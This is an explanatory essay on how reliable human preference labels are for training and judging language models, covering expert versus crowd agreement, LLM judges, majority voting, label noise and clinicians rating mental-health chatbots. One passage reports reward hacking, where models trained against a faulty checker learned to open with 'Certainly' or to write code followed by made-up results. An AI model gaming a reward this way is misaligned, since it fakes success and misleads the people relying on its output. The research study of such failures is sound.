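MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, provides the kind of baseline that MultiPref lacks. The benchmark's own authors and 58 recruited raters judged answers from six models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, calls the recruits experts, though most were graduate students. On the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, Jha found that the two groups' labels differed on 30.5% and that they picked opposite winners on 8.5%.

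In the original paper, leaving out ties, an author and a recruit picked the same winner 83% of the time on the first part of a question and 86% on the second. Two recruits did so 81% and 82% of the time. Authors thus agreed with recruits at least as often as recruits agreed with each other, so the reversals Jha counted on MT-Bench seem to come from differences between individuals rather than between the groups.

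Two sites where the public votes on models' answers provide a sharper contrast, although their users are volunteers rather than paid crowdworkers. For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), graduate students at Berkeley rejudged 160 of the site's comparisons without knowing which model wrote each answer. They checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per comparison. PhD students similarly rejudged comparisons for *VisionArena* (2024), which covers models that answer questions about images. The table shows how often two people agreed, leaving out ties for MT-Bench and VisionArena.

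| Data | Author or user with expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first part | 83% | 81% |
| MT-Bench, second part | 86% | 82% |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | 73% and 78% | 90% |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74% and 83% | 79% |
| VisionArena | 72% | 77% |

In most of these comparisons, users agreed with experts less often than experts agreed with each other, typically by 5 to 15 points. *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of its gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. That is plausible given how much longer the students spent, but it means the gap partly reflects effort rather than expertise. Users also had the advantage of having written the prompts and knowing what they wanted.

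*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparison closer to how companies work. Two groups judged the same 209 pairs of answers. The paper's "experts" were highly educated in-house raters who had gone through several rounds of training in labelling, and the others were outside raters hired from the general public. The prompts covered subjects including general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics, and each group judged the first answer better than, the same as or worse than the second. The groups gave the same judgment on 70% of the pairs and opposite judgments on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. Among pairs with a winner, they agreed on 77% and named opposite winners on 6.5%. These shares don't add up to 100%, so the subset must include pairs that one group considered equal. Without agreement rates inside each group, it is again unclear how much of the disagreement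 the training explains.

Disagreement between two groups of raters does not show which group is right or, on matters of taste, that either is wrong. Jha's comparison has no answer key and does not treat the expert label as correct. The fact-checking in *Chatbot Arena* is some reason to trust the students over the users on factual points, but that reason hardly applies to experts who simply have a degree and read at normal speed.

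### Rankings of models

Many people use preference data only to rank models, and for that purpose the choice of raters seemed not to matter. Jha ranked MultiPref's six models by expert labels and then by crowd labels, and got the same order. The two groups of raters on MT-Bench also produced identical rankings. Individual disagreements largely canceled out, since a model that lost some comparisons under the crowd's labels won others.

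Jha argues that this result owed a lot to luck and to the small number of models. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbors in the ranking swap places only if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. The difference between two models' changes has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The gaps between neighbors were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, and the two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping.

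If ten models were spread evenly over the same range of about 20 points, neighbors would be 2.2 points apart. Each pair of neighbors would then have about a 20% chance of swapping, assuming the changes follow a bell curve. Multiplying the unrounded chances of no swap across the nine pairs gives 0.14, so the probability that at least one model changes rank is 0.86. The same calculation gives 0.28 for six evenly spaced models and 0.9997 for twenty.

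The arithmetic is correct, but the claim is weaker than it may sound, because a ranking counts as changed if any two neighbors trade places. In the ten-model example, one would expect about two such swaps, all between models of nearly equal quality, and the best model would remain far above the worst. Some of the change in win rates is also noise. A rough calculation from Jha's figures suggests that two groups of raters from the same population would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point on this much data. More comparisons per model would reduce that noise. The measured standard deviation is 1.9 points, so experts and crowdworkers probably do favor slightly different models.

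Jha trusts the extrapolation because a separate simulation, which repeatedly resampled the real pairs, also changed the six-model ranking 28% of the time. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculated 28% assumes evenly spaced models and the real ones were not evenly spaced. The two models only 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping by themselves, so the same method must give more than 28% when applied to the real gaps, and it gives about 60%.

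Other data suggest that different groups produce similar but not identical rankings. In *VisionArena*, the rank correlation between users and experts was 0.87, where 1 would mean the same order. In *Chatbot Arena*, users preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81% of the comparisons, and the two students preferred it more often, in 89% and 87%.

Experts and crowd raters can also reach opposite overall verdicts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 people from leading graduate creative writing programs and 516 college-educated readers chose between short literary passages by trained writers and by AI models. The general readers came from Prolific, a site that supplies paid study participants, and neither group was told which passages were AI-written. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the reported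 odds ratios for writing quality were 0.13 for the creative writing group and 1.82 for the general readers. These correspond to choosing the AI's passage about 27% and 57% of the time.

The trained readers had also written the human passages, although nobody judged their own, so they may have favored the kind of writing they had learned to produce. They agreed with each other far more (a kappa of 0.41) than the general readers did (0.08). After the researchers trained a model on each imitated author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI's passages, 58% to 42% among trained readers and 70% to 30% among general readers. Whether the two groups disagreed therefore depended on what they were judging.

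Jha warns more broadly about uses of preference data that don't average over many comparisons. A reward model learns from one label at a time, and developers usually evaluate an LLM judge by counting how often it matches human labels. A stable ranking doesn't show that the individual labels are reliable. Jha tested only the LLM judges, so the effect on reward models remains a conjecture.

### Whether LLM judges side with experts or with the crowd

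An LLM judge's measured agreement with "humans" can depend on whether the researchers hired experts or crowdworkers. Jha had three openly available models judge samples of 2,500 MultiPref pairs, showing the answers in each pair in both orders. All three models matched the crowd's label more often than the experts', by 4 to 7 points. Yan and colleagues reported the opposite for GPT-4, which matched their in-house experts on 64% of 85 selected pairs and the outside raters on 44%.

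*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) also used GPT-4 as a judge, comparing it with dietitians, clinical psychologists and lay users on 25 pairs of answers in dietetics and 25 in clinical psychology.

| Source | Judge | Match with crowd or lay raters | Match with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 54% | 47% |
| Jha | Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 43% |
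| Jha | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 47% | 43% |
| *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* | GPT-4 | 80% | 64% (diet), 60% (mental health) |
| *Chatbot Arena* | GPT-4 | 76% | 76% to 81% |
| Yan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 44% | 64% |

The choice of judge could explain part of the conflict. Jha's judges are much newer than GPT-4 and come from other companies, which trained them on other preference data. Jha suggests that such data often comes from crowdworkers and that a judge might learn their preferences from it, but couldn't test this without knowing what data the companies had used. The choice of judge can't explain all of the conflict, because GPT-4 sided with lay users on health questions and with experts elsewhere.

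How the pairs were selected probably matters more. Staff looked for the 85 pairs among cases where the two groups had given inconsistent labels. If they tended to pick cases where the outside raters had missed a plain mistake, such as a wrong sum, any competent judge would side with the experts. The figures also don't fit a sample made up only of disputes. GPT-4 can match at most one group on each disputed pair, so its rates of agreement with the two groups could not add up to more than 100%, but they add up to 108%. Yan and colleagues also say that the experts differed from both GPT-4 and the outside raters in 9% of cases. Taken literally, the three figures imply that the groups had agreed on at least 62% of the 85 pairs. Either the sample contained many undisputed pairs, or the team counted consistency in some unusual way. The 20-point gap is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4 would behave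 on ordinary data.

The experts in these papers also had different skills. MultiPref's experts had degrees, while Yan and colleagues' experts had practiced labelling. An LLM judge could easily agree with trained in-house raters but not with people who know the subject. Dietitians and psychologists, for instance, preferred short, simple answers that would not overwhelm a client, whereas GPT-4 tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer.

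Agreement between experts and crowdworkers also depends on the subject. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts, crowdworkers and LLMs rated replies to people sharing their troubles, and the paper gives examples where the LLMs agreed with the experts rather than the crowdworkers. For replies that the typical expert found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations, while no two experts disagreed in this way. The 48% exaggerates how far a typical crowdworker was from the experts, because adding raters makes it more likely that at least one will disagree.

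Jha's result is fairly fragile. The 4-to-7-point range covers only pairs where the judge gave consistent answers in both orders. Over all pairs, the main analysis Jha had committed to in advance, the lean toward the crowd was 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points for the three judges, and the margin of error extended to zero for two of them. An earlier run of Qwen3.6-27B on half as many pairs had not met Jha's standard for a replication.

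The expert labels may also be noisier. If the two experts disagreed more often than the two crowdworkers did, their combined label would be harder for any judge to match, whichever kinds of answers it favored. Jha first favored this kind of explanation but dropped it because it predicted that more consistent judges would lean further toward the crowd, and they leaned less. The crowdworkers' disagreement rate, which is missing, would help settle the question.

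### How much the format of the task changes labels

Two groups judging the same answers may give different labels because their tasks are set up differently. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, measured this effect by changing the format while keeping the people and answers the same. After an hour of training, 33 students from a graduate computer science course labeled 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Two students labeled each pair. In one format, they compared the two answers and could pick either or neither. In the other, they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one.

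| What changes | Same preference | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The format, with the same person | 60% | 0.50 |
| The person, when both compare the replies | 59% | 0.40 |
| The person, when both score each reply | 54% | 0.38 |

When the format changed, students changed their own preference on 40% of the pairs. Two different students using the same format disagreed on 41% to 46%. Changing the format and changing the student therefore had nearly the same effect on raw agreement, but changing the student had a somewhat larger effect on kappa. Most of the changes were between a preference and no preference. If a pair counts as a match whenever either label is "neither", students agreed with themselves across formats 88% of the time.

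The format explains only part of the 40%. The students did the two tasks at different times, and some would have changed their minds even if they had repeated the same task. Dsouza and Kovatchev did not have students repeat either task for comparison. They also told students to judge "quality" without defining it, which left more room for the format to influence the choice.

The two formats also differed in which pairs raters disagreed on. The researchers called a pair ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least three points apart. The overlap between the two formats' ambiguous pairs was only 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the same pairs. Filtering out ambiguous pairs would therefore remove mostly different data depending on the format. Agreement was no better when people compared replies than when they scored them separately, although comparison is the usual practice, partly because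 researchers assumed that it gives cleaner labels.

This experiment doesn't directly compare the effects of format and expertise. Its raters were all students, and its other comparison was between them and language models with at most 8 billion parameters, whose labels matched people's less well than people's matched each other. Still, the effect of format was large compared with the gaps between groups on MT-Bench and VisionArena, where replacing an expert with someone from the other group changed agreement by about 5 points or less. Jha found an even stronger effect of format in an LLM judge, which repeated its earlier judgment on only 47% of 500 pairs when it had to give its verdict as a bare number instead of in a structured data format.

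## Whether several crowd labels can replace one expert label

Crowd labels usually cost less than expert labels, so a developer could buy several for each item and keep the most common answer. The claim that a few non-experts can equal an expert goes back to *Cheap and Fast* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008), in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk did five language tasks, such as recognizing the emotion in a text or putting events in order. Their labels showed high agreement with existing expert labels. Any fluent reader can attempt those tasks, so the result may not apply to judging answers that require specialist knowledge, such as whether a drug dose is right.

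### How majority voting works

Suppose three raters each pick the better of two answers with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Together these come to

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p)

| Accuracy of each rater | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
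| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

Taking the majority vote of three raters improves accuracy most when each rater is correct about 79% of the time. It doesn't improve accuracy when raters are guessing, and it reduces accuracy when most raters fall for the same kind of wrong answer.

Stiennon and colleagues tested this with three contractors on some of their summary comparisons. A single contractor agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common label among the three agreed with them 77% of the time. If the researchers were always right and the contractors' errors were independent, we would expect 81%.

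The researchers made mistakes too, however. Their 73% agreement with each other implies that each was right about 84% of the time. If errors are independent, a contractor with accuracy p and a researcher with accuracy q agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If a researcher is right 84% of the time (q), 72% agreement implies that a single contractor is right about 82% of the time (p). A majority vote of three such contractors would be right 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher 78% of the time, close to the measured 77%. By this estimate, voting raised accuracy by almost ten points but agreement by only five.

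The fit is encouraging but loose. The 73% comes from a different subset of the comparisons, and the paper gives no margin of error for the three-contractor result. Its other agreement rates have standard errors of 2 to 4 points, so the data can't clearly distinguish 78% from 81%. They do count against the pessimistic possibility that everyone knew the answer to 44% of pairs and guessed on the rest. In that case, a single contractor would still have agreed with researchers 72% of the time, but voting would have added nothing.

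### Errors that voting leaves in place

Voting removes independent errors because they rarely fall on the same item. Suppose raters are still right 80% of the time, but 10% of the pairs contain a flaw that leads all of them to the wrong label, such as a convincing invented statute. On the other 90% of pairs, each rater is right 89% of the time, independently. A majority of three is then right on 87% of all pairs and a majority of five on 89%, compared with 90% and 94% if all errors were independent. Adding more raters cannot raise accuracy above 90%, because they would all mislabel the flawed pairs.

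A preference for long answers is probably one such shared error. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a rule favoring length reproduces about 57% of the human labels in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Some longer answers are better, so only part of this preference is a mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters working under the same conditions can also drift in the same direction on certain prompts, but it does not measure how often they do.

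Language models also share errors. *Checking the Checkers*, a review by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that nine leading LLM judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Labels from three crowdworkers who all consult the same model may therefore be worth little more than a label from one.

### A crowd majority against one expert

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared a crowd majority with an expert. Six Prolific workers judged whether German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether they portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant if both answers were yes. Most comments in the evaluation set had labels from three workers, and the rest had labels from all six. An expert then judged 120 of these comments without seeing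 the crowd's answers.

| Comments | Number | Expert agreed with crowd majority |
|---|---|---|
| Workers unanimous | 81 | 96.3% |
| Workers split | 39 | 71.8% |
| All | 120 | 88.3% |

The expert's average kappa with individual workers was 0.65, while the workers' average kappa with each other was 0.47. Hakimi and colleagues take this as a reason to combine the workers' labels, and one would expect this gap if the workers shared the expert's standard but applied it less consistently. But the two kappas cover different samples. The expert's 120 comments included a higher share of anti-immigrant comments than the full set of 1,200, and that alone can change kappa.

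A second expert would have made the result easier to interpret. The 95% interval around 88.3% runs from about 81% to 93%, and two experts might well have agreed at a rate within or above that range. The workers had also passed a qualification test, and the design of the task probably helped them. In an earlier pilot, ten other workers answered a single question about whether the comment was anti-immigrant, and their kappa was only 0.175.

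Split votes helped identify the comments where the expert disagreed with the majority, since the workers had split on 11 of those 14. If the expert had labeled only the 39 split comments and the crowd's unanimous labels had been kept for the rest, the final labels would have matched the expert's on 117 of the 120 comments. The expert would have done about a third of the work.

### Weighting raters without gold labels

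A simple majority vote counts a careless rater's label as much as a careful one's. If one rater is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time, which is worse than the best rater alone. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to find the best rater without gold labels, and Hakimi and colleagues used it to check their majority labels.

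The method can start by treating the majority answers as provisionally correct. It estimates how often each rater gives each label when the provisional answer is "yes" and when it is "no". It then recalculates the probable answer to every item, giving more weight to raters with lower estimated error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. A rater who is equally accurate on both labels gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rater's accuracy. The 90% rater gets 2.2 and the 60% raters get 0.4 each, so the best rater outvotes the other two.

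Weighting raters by their estimated reliability only works if they label some of the same items. Because the method estimates reliability from agreement, it gives less weight to a rater who avoids an error that most others share.

The standard version assumes that a rater's error rates are the same for every item, which was doubtful for the TikTok comments. In the main round, one worker labeled 37% of comments anti-immigrant, while the others labeled 16% to 29%. Hakimi and colleagues found that this worker was about 40 points stricter than the others on comments about welfare and economic competition, but close to them on comments campaigning for the AfD, a far-right party. Correcting for the worker's average strictness would therefore correct too little on welfare comments and too much elsewhere.

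Preferences are harder still, because two careful raters can prefer different answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Humans Help LLMs* that checking raters against an expert therefore works poorly, and propose measuring how consistent each rater is with themselves.

Asking raters to explain their choices is a weaker check than it seems. In Wu (2026), *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 Prolific participants chose one answer from each of several pairs and then justified some of their choices. In 200 cases, the website showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They objected in only 9% of these cases, and many wrote reasons for preferring the rejected answer.

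### What random label errors do to trained models

Paying for extra votes makes less sense if wrong labels do little harm to training. Researchers test this by flipping some labels and training on the result. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports such an experiment with Anthropic's helpfulness data and a set of Reddit summaries. In some runs, a reward model picked the best of 20 answers, and GPT-5 compared that answer with the language model's ordinary answer. Other runs used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, and GPT-5 compared the model's answers with those from before this training. A win rate of 50% in these comparisons means no improvement.

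| Model and method | Data | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, reward model | Dialogue | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, reward model | Summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, reward model | Dialogue | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, reward model | Summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | Dialogue | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
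| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | Summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |

Flipping the first 20% of labels lowered performance by 2 to 8 points, and flipping another 20% lowered it by a further 7 to 13. The true error rates were higher than 20% and 40% because the original labels already contained mistakes. Liu and colleagues cite error rates above 20% in many preference datasets. If a fifth of the original labels were wrong, random flips of 20% and 40% would bring the totals to 32% and 44%. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) also found that performance fell faster at higher error rates. Below a 30% error rate, ten more points of error lowered performance by less than ten points, but above 40% they could lower it by 20 to 30.

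More data can make up for some random errors. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a third of 300,000 simulated labels were wrong, and larger reward models still improved roughly as the theory predicted. The paper suggests that noisy labels require more comparisons before the errors average out.

A rule of thumb from learning theory is that, if errors are random, a label that is right with probability p carries about (2p − 1)² as much information as a perfect one. That is 0.41 for a contractor who is right 82% of the time and 0.16 for one who is right 70% of the time. Discarding the weaker contractor's labels therefore still loses some information, which may be why dropping the workers who agreed least with researchers did not help Stiennon and colleagues' reward model.

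By the same rule, it is better to label more pairs than to label the same pair several times. Three labels from 82%-accurate contractors are worth about 1.2 perfect labels if each is on a different pair, but only about 0.7 if all three are on the same pair and are combined by vote into one label that is 92% accurate. OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison in that project, to cover as many comparisons as possible. Voting is more useful for test data, where a wrong label counts against a model that answered correctly, although this matters less when the aim is only to rank models.

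The type of mistake matters too. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels that recorded how strongly a rater preferred an answer. When they replaced half of the labels with random ones, the average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84% to 76%. When they moved half of the labels one step up or down the scale, it fell only to 83%, presumably because a small step rarely changes which answer wins. These shifts, which they call systematic, were equally likely to go in either direction, so the experiment doesn't test a bias that all raters share.

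Wu found that labeling errors did the most harm on close calls. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score nearly wiped out what two small reward models had learned, while flipping the 30% with the largest difference left most of it intact. This is worrying because people presumably make more mistakes on close calls. However, *Impact of Preference Noise* found that three kinds of simulated error did similar harm at the same error rate, so it is unclear how general Wu's result is.

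Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the damage from wrong labels. When Wu flipped 10% of labels at random, the smaller reward model lost only 0.9 points of accuracy but reversed its preference on 11% of the test pairs.

### What systematic errors do

Models can learn a systematic error as if it were part of the task. The clearest experiments use automatic checkers instead of human raters. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sums with decimals and added faults to a perfect checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. The researchers then made the checker accept any answer containing a particular word. With "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with that word and stopped improving too early. With "python", it learned to write code followed by made-up results. According to Gupta and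 Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

The "python" fault could ruin training even though few answers triggered it at first, because training rewarded the model for triggering it more often. A reward model that has learned a bias from its raters could be exploited in the same way. The parallel is imperfect because a preference for long answers is a much weaker signal than a rule that accepts any answer containing the right word. In the same experiments, a faulty rule that applied only half the time did not come to dominate training.

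Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies of automatic rewards concludes that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. Random errors can still do harm, though. One model they describe lost only about 4 points on a mathematics test when 40% of questions had reversed rewards, but another collapsed at 30%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that mistakes in real reference answers are often systematic, so experiments with random reversals may understate the harm.

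*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) provides some direct evidence from preference data. It compared how superficial features of answers correlated with the preferences of people and of trained preference models. The average correlation was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people, so the models favored features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. The paper attributes this to the training data, where such features were more common in the preferred answers.

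Correcting real labels also seems to help. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed labels that a model judged wrong, 25% of them in Anthropic's data and 20% in the Reddit summaries, and DPO then produced better models. Because a model chose the corrections, some of the gain may come from labels that were easier for another model to learn. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that adding 12 million unfiltered preference pairs to a small starting set barely improved its reward model, while 290,000 carefully selected pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model. If random errors had been the only problem, the unfiltered pairs should have helped more.

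### The cost of a correct label

Hakimi and colleagues paid crowdworkers £9 an hour. Including the platform's fee, they spent $416 on about 8,150 individual judgments, or 5 cents each. The comments were short, and workers labeled about 310 an hour. At Mercor's average of $86 an hour, an expert working at the same speed would cost about 27 cents per label, slightly more than the price of five crowd labels.

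The table shows what this would mean for 1,000 items, assuming that crowdworkers are right 80% of the time and experts 95%. These accuracies do not come from the TikTok study. The shared-error columns use the earlier example, in which every crowdworker is wrong on the same 10% of items, and assume that the expert is still right 95% of the time.

| Labels per item | Total cost | Correct, independent errors | Cost per correct label | Correct, shared errors | Cost per correct label |
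|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crowd | $51 | 800 | 6¢ | 800 | 6¢ |
| Three crowd | $153 | 896 | 17¢ | 869 | 18¢ |
| Five crowd | $255 | 942 | 27¢ | 890 | 29¢ |
| One expert | $274 | 950 | 29¢ | 950 | 29¢ |

Collecting one crowd label per item costs by far the least per correct label, but it leaves 200 wrong labels that nobody can identify. Five crowdworkers nearly match the expert on price and accuracy if their errors are independent. If their errors are shared, they cost about the same but make more than twice as many mistakes.

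Preference comparisons take longer to label than short comments. In Skywork-Reward-V2, each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated 10 to 70 cents. If experts and crowdworkers slow down by the same factor, the ratio of their prices stays the same, but an expert who stops to check facts will cost more.

A lawyer paid the $400 an hour that recruiters have offered would cost $1.28 per label at the TikTok pace, as much as 25 crowd labels. A majority vote of those 25 would be very reliable on a question that most crowdworkers can answer, but on a legal point that each gets right only 40% of the time, it would be wrong about 85% of the time.

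Sending the expert only the items that split the crowd can save money when unanimous crowds are rarely wrong. If a third of items are split, as in the TikTok sample, collecting three crowd labels on each of 1,000 items and having an expert decide the split ones would cost about $240, compared with $274 for having the expert label everything. With the $400 lawyer as the expert, the combined approach would cost about $570 instead of $1,280.

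## How far domain experts agree with one another

Paying extra for an expert's label makes most sense if another expert would give a similar one. Developers already rely heavily on expert judgment in sensitive areas. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts when it changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). The two experts who labeled each pair of responses in MultiPref gave different labels about half the time, but many of those pairs were matters of taste. In 2026, two teams measured agreement among mental health clinicians on whether chatbots' answers were safe and helpful, and got very different results.

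### Three psychiatrists rating single answers

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from suicidal thoughts to ADHD. Four language models answered each message, for a total of 360 answers. Three certified psychiatrists then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using a written description of each score. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing where they differed.

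| Factor | ICC, single rater | Alpha | Mean, rater A | Mean, rater B | Mean, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
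| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Researchers usually call an ICC below 0.40 poor, and all eight factors were well below that. For all factors combined, the ICC was 0.269 and alpha was 0.147. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICC to 0.525, which is only fair.

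Agreement is lowest on boundaries, which covers how clearly a chatbot explains its limits and when to seek professional help. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers (92%) a 2 on this factor. Rater A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

A consistent difference in strictness is enough to make alpha negative, so a negative value doesn't necessarily mean that the psychiatrists ranked the answers in opposite orders. If two raters gave every answer a 4 and a third gave every answer a 2, alpha would be −0.5. The ICC for boundaries is slightly above zero, so the psychiatrists' scores tended to rise and fall together, though only barely.

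These figures were also low because the answers varied little in quality. They came from well-known commercial and open models, and most scored fairly well. When nearly every answer deserves a 4 or a 5, two raters can stay within a point of each other and still have an ICC close to zero. On average, a score was about half a point from the mean of the three psychiatrists' scores for that answer. The low ICCs therefore show that one psychiatrist's score is a poor guide to which of these answers was better, but not that the psychiatrists would have disagreed about a plainly dangerous answer.

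The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the two harm scales. In the main text, Jafari and colleagues say that higher scores mean more potential harm, and conclude that C rated the answers the most harmful and least helpful of the three psychiatrists. But the rubric in their appendix, which the psychiatrists saw as they worked, runs from 1 (death or irreversible harm is likely) to 5 (no foreseeable harm). On that scale, C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 mean that C rated the answers the least harmful. The main text's interpretation is hard to believe, because it would mean C thought almost every answer was likely to cause death or irreversible harm. C was apparently lenient about harm and strict about empathy and boundaries.

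Experts disagreed somewhat more on the most serious topics. Their scores for answers about suicidal thoughts were an average of 0.60 points from the mean score, compared with 0.46 for ADHD, the topic with the least disagreement. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 would give an average distance of 0.67, and scores of 4, 4 and 5 would give 0.44. The 95% interval for the gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD runs from 0.02 to 0.26 points, so the gap could be very small. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the topics with the most disagreement, although disagreement was marginally higher for hallucinations than for either. Seven of the ten answers with the most disagreement concerned suicide or self-harm.

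In interviews after the scoring, the psychiatrists described three different outlooks:

- Rater A put safety first. A asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and usually passed answers that avoided this even if they offered limited help.
- Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. For B, a safe but cold reply that made someone close the chat was a failure.
- Rater C stressed culture and circumstances. Since a chatbot can't know who is reading or what support they have, C wanted it to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional.

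On boundaries, Expert A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Expert C gave high scores only to answers with an explicit reminder, and was surprised by how few had one.

### Six clinicians with a detailed form

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, a safety benchmark for chatbots that talk to people at risk of suicide. Language models played the users in 90 conversations with three chatbots. Six clinicians took part (two psychologists and four counselors or family therapists), and three of the six rated each conversation.

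The clinicians rated five things: whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked directly about safety, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and respected the limits of AI. They rated each as best practice, suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, potentially very harmful, or not relevant. They based these ratings on a 30-item form rather than an overall impression. Each item described a specific behavior and corresponded to one rating, and the most serious problem they found determined the result.

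Three clinicians each gave five ratings to 90 conversations, producing 450 sets of three ratings. Alpha was 0.77, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.82. All three clinicians agreed on 336 sets (74.7%), two of the three agreed on 113, and all three differed on one. A random pair of clinicians therefore agreed about 83% of the time.

Some of this agreement could have been automatic. If a clinician decided that a user had shown no sign of risk, the form marked the other four ratings "not relevant", so agreement on that one question would count five times. Bentley and colleagues recalculated alpha without the four automatic ratings wherever any clinician had triggered the rule. In a separate check, they dropped every set with a "not relevant" rating and weighted large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Alpha ranged from 0.76 to 0.81 across these checks, so the rule doesn't explain the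 high figure.

In 27.5% of the 229 disagreeing pairs, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other chose "potentially very harmful". This probably happens because the most serious problem determines the overall rating. If one clinician thinks a chatbot failed to offer a crisis line and another thinks it did enough, that single item can move the rating from one end of the scale to the other.

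### Why the two results differ

| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three psychiatrists with varied specialties and outlooks | Six clinicians from one company |
| Material | 360 single answers | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Subject | Ten kinds of risk | Suicide risk |
| Judgment | A score from 1 to 5 on eight factors | 30 specific items, converted by rule into five ratings |
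| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training, practice and feedback during the work |
| Spread of ratings | Mostly toward the good end | 31% best practice, 34% suboptimal, 24% potentially very harmful |
| Alpha | 0.147 | 0.77 |

The rubrics are the most interesting difference, most clearly in how they handle boundaries. VERA-MH's form settles the question that divided raters A and C by classing a chatbot that never reminds the user it is an AI as suboptimal but not dangerous. Clinicians can apply that rule whether they think the reminder is essential or unnecessary. Jafari and colleagues' rubric also described every score, but most of its descriptions were matters of degree. For example, an answer with "multiple validating statements" earned a 4 for empathy, and one that conveyed "deep understanding" earned a 5.

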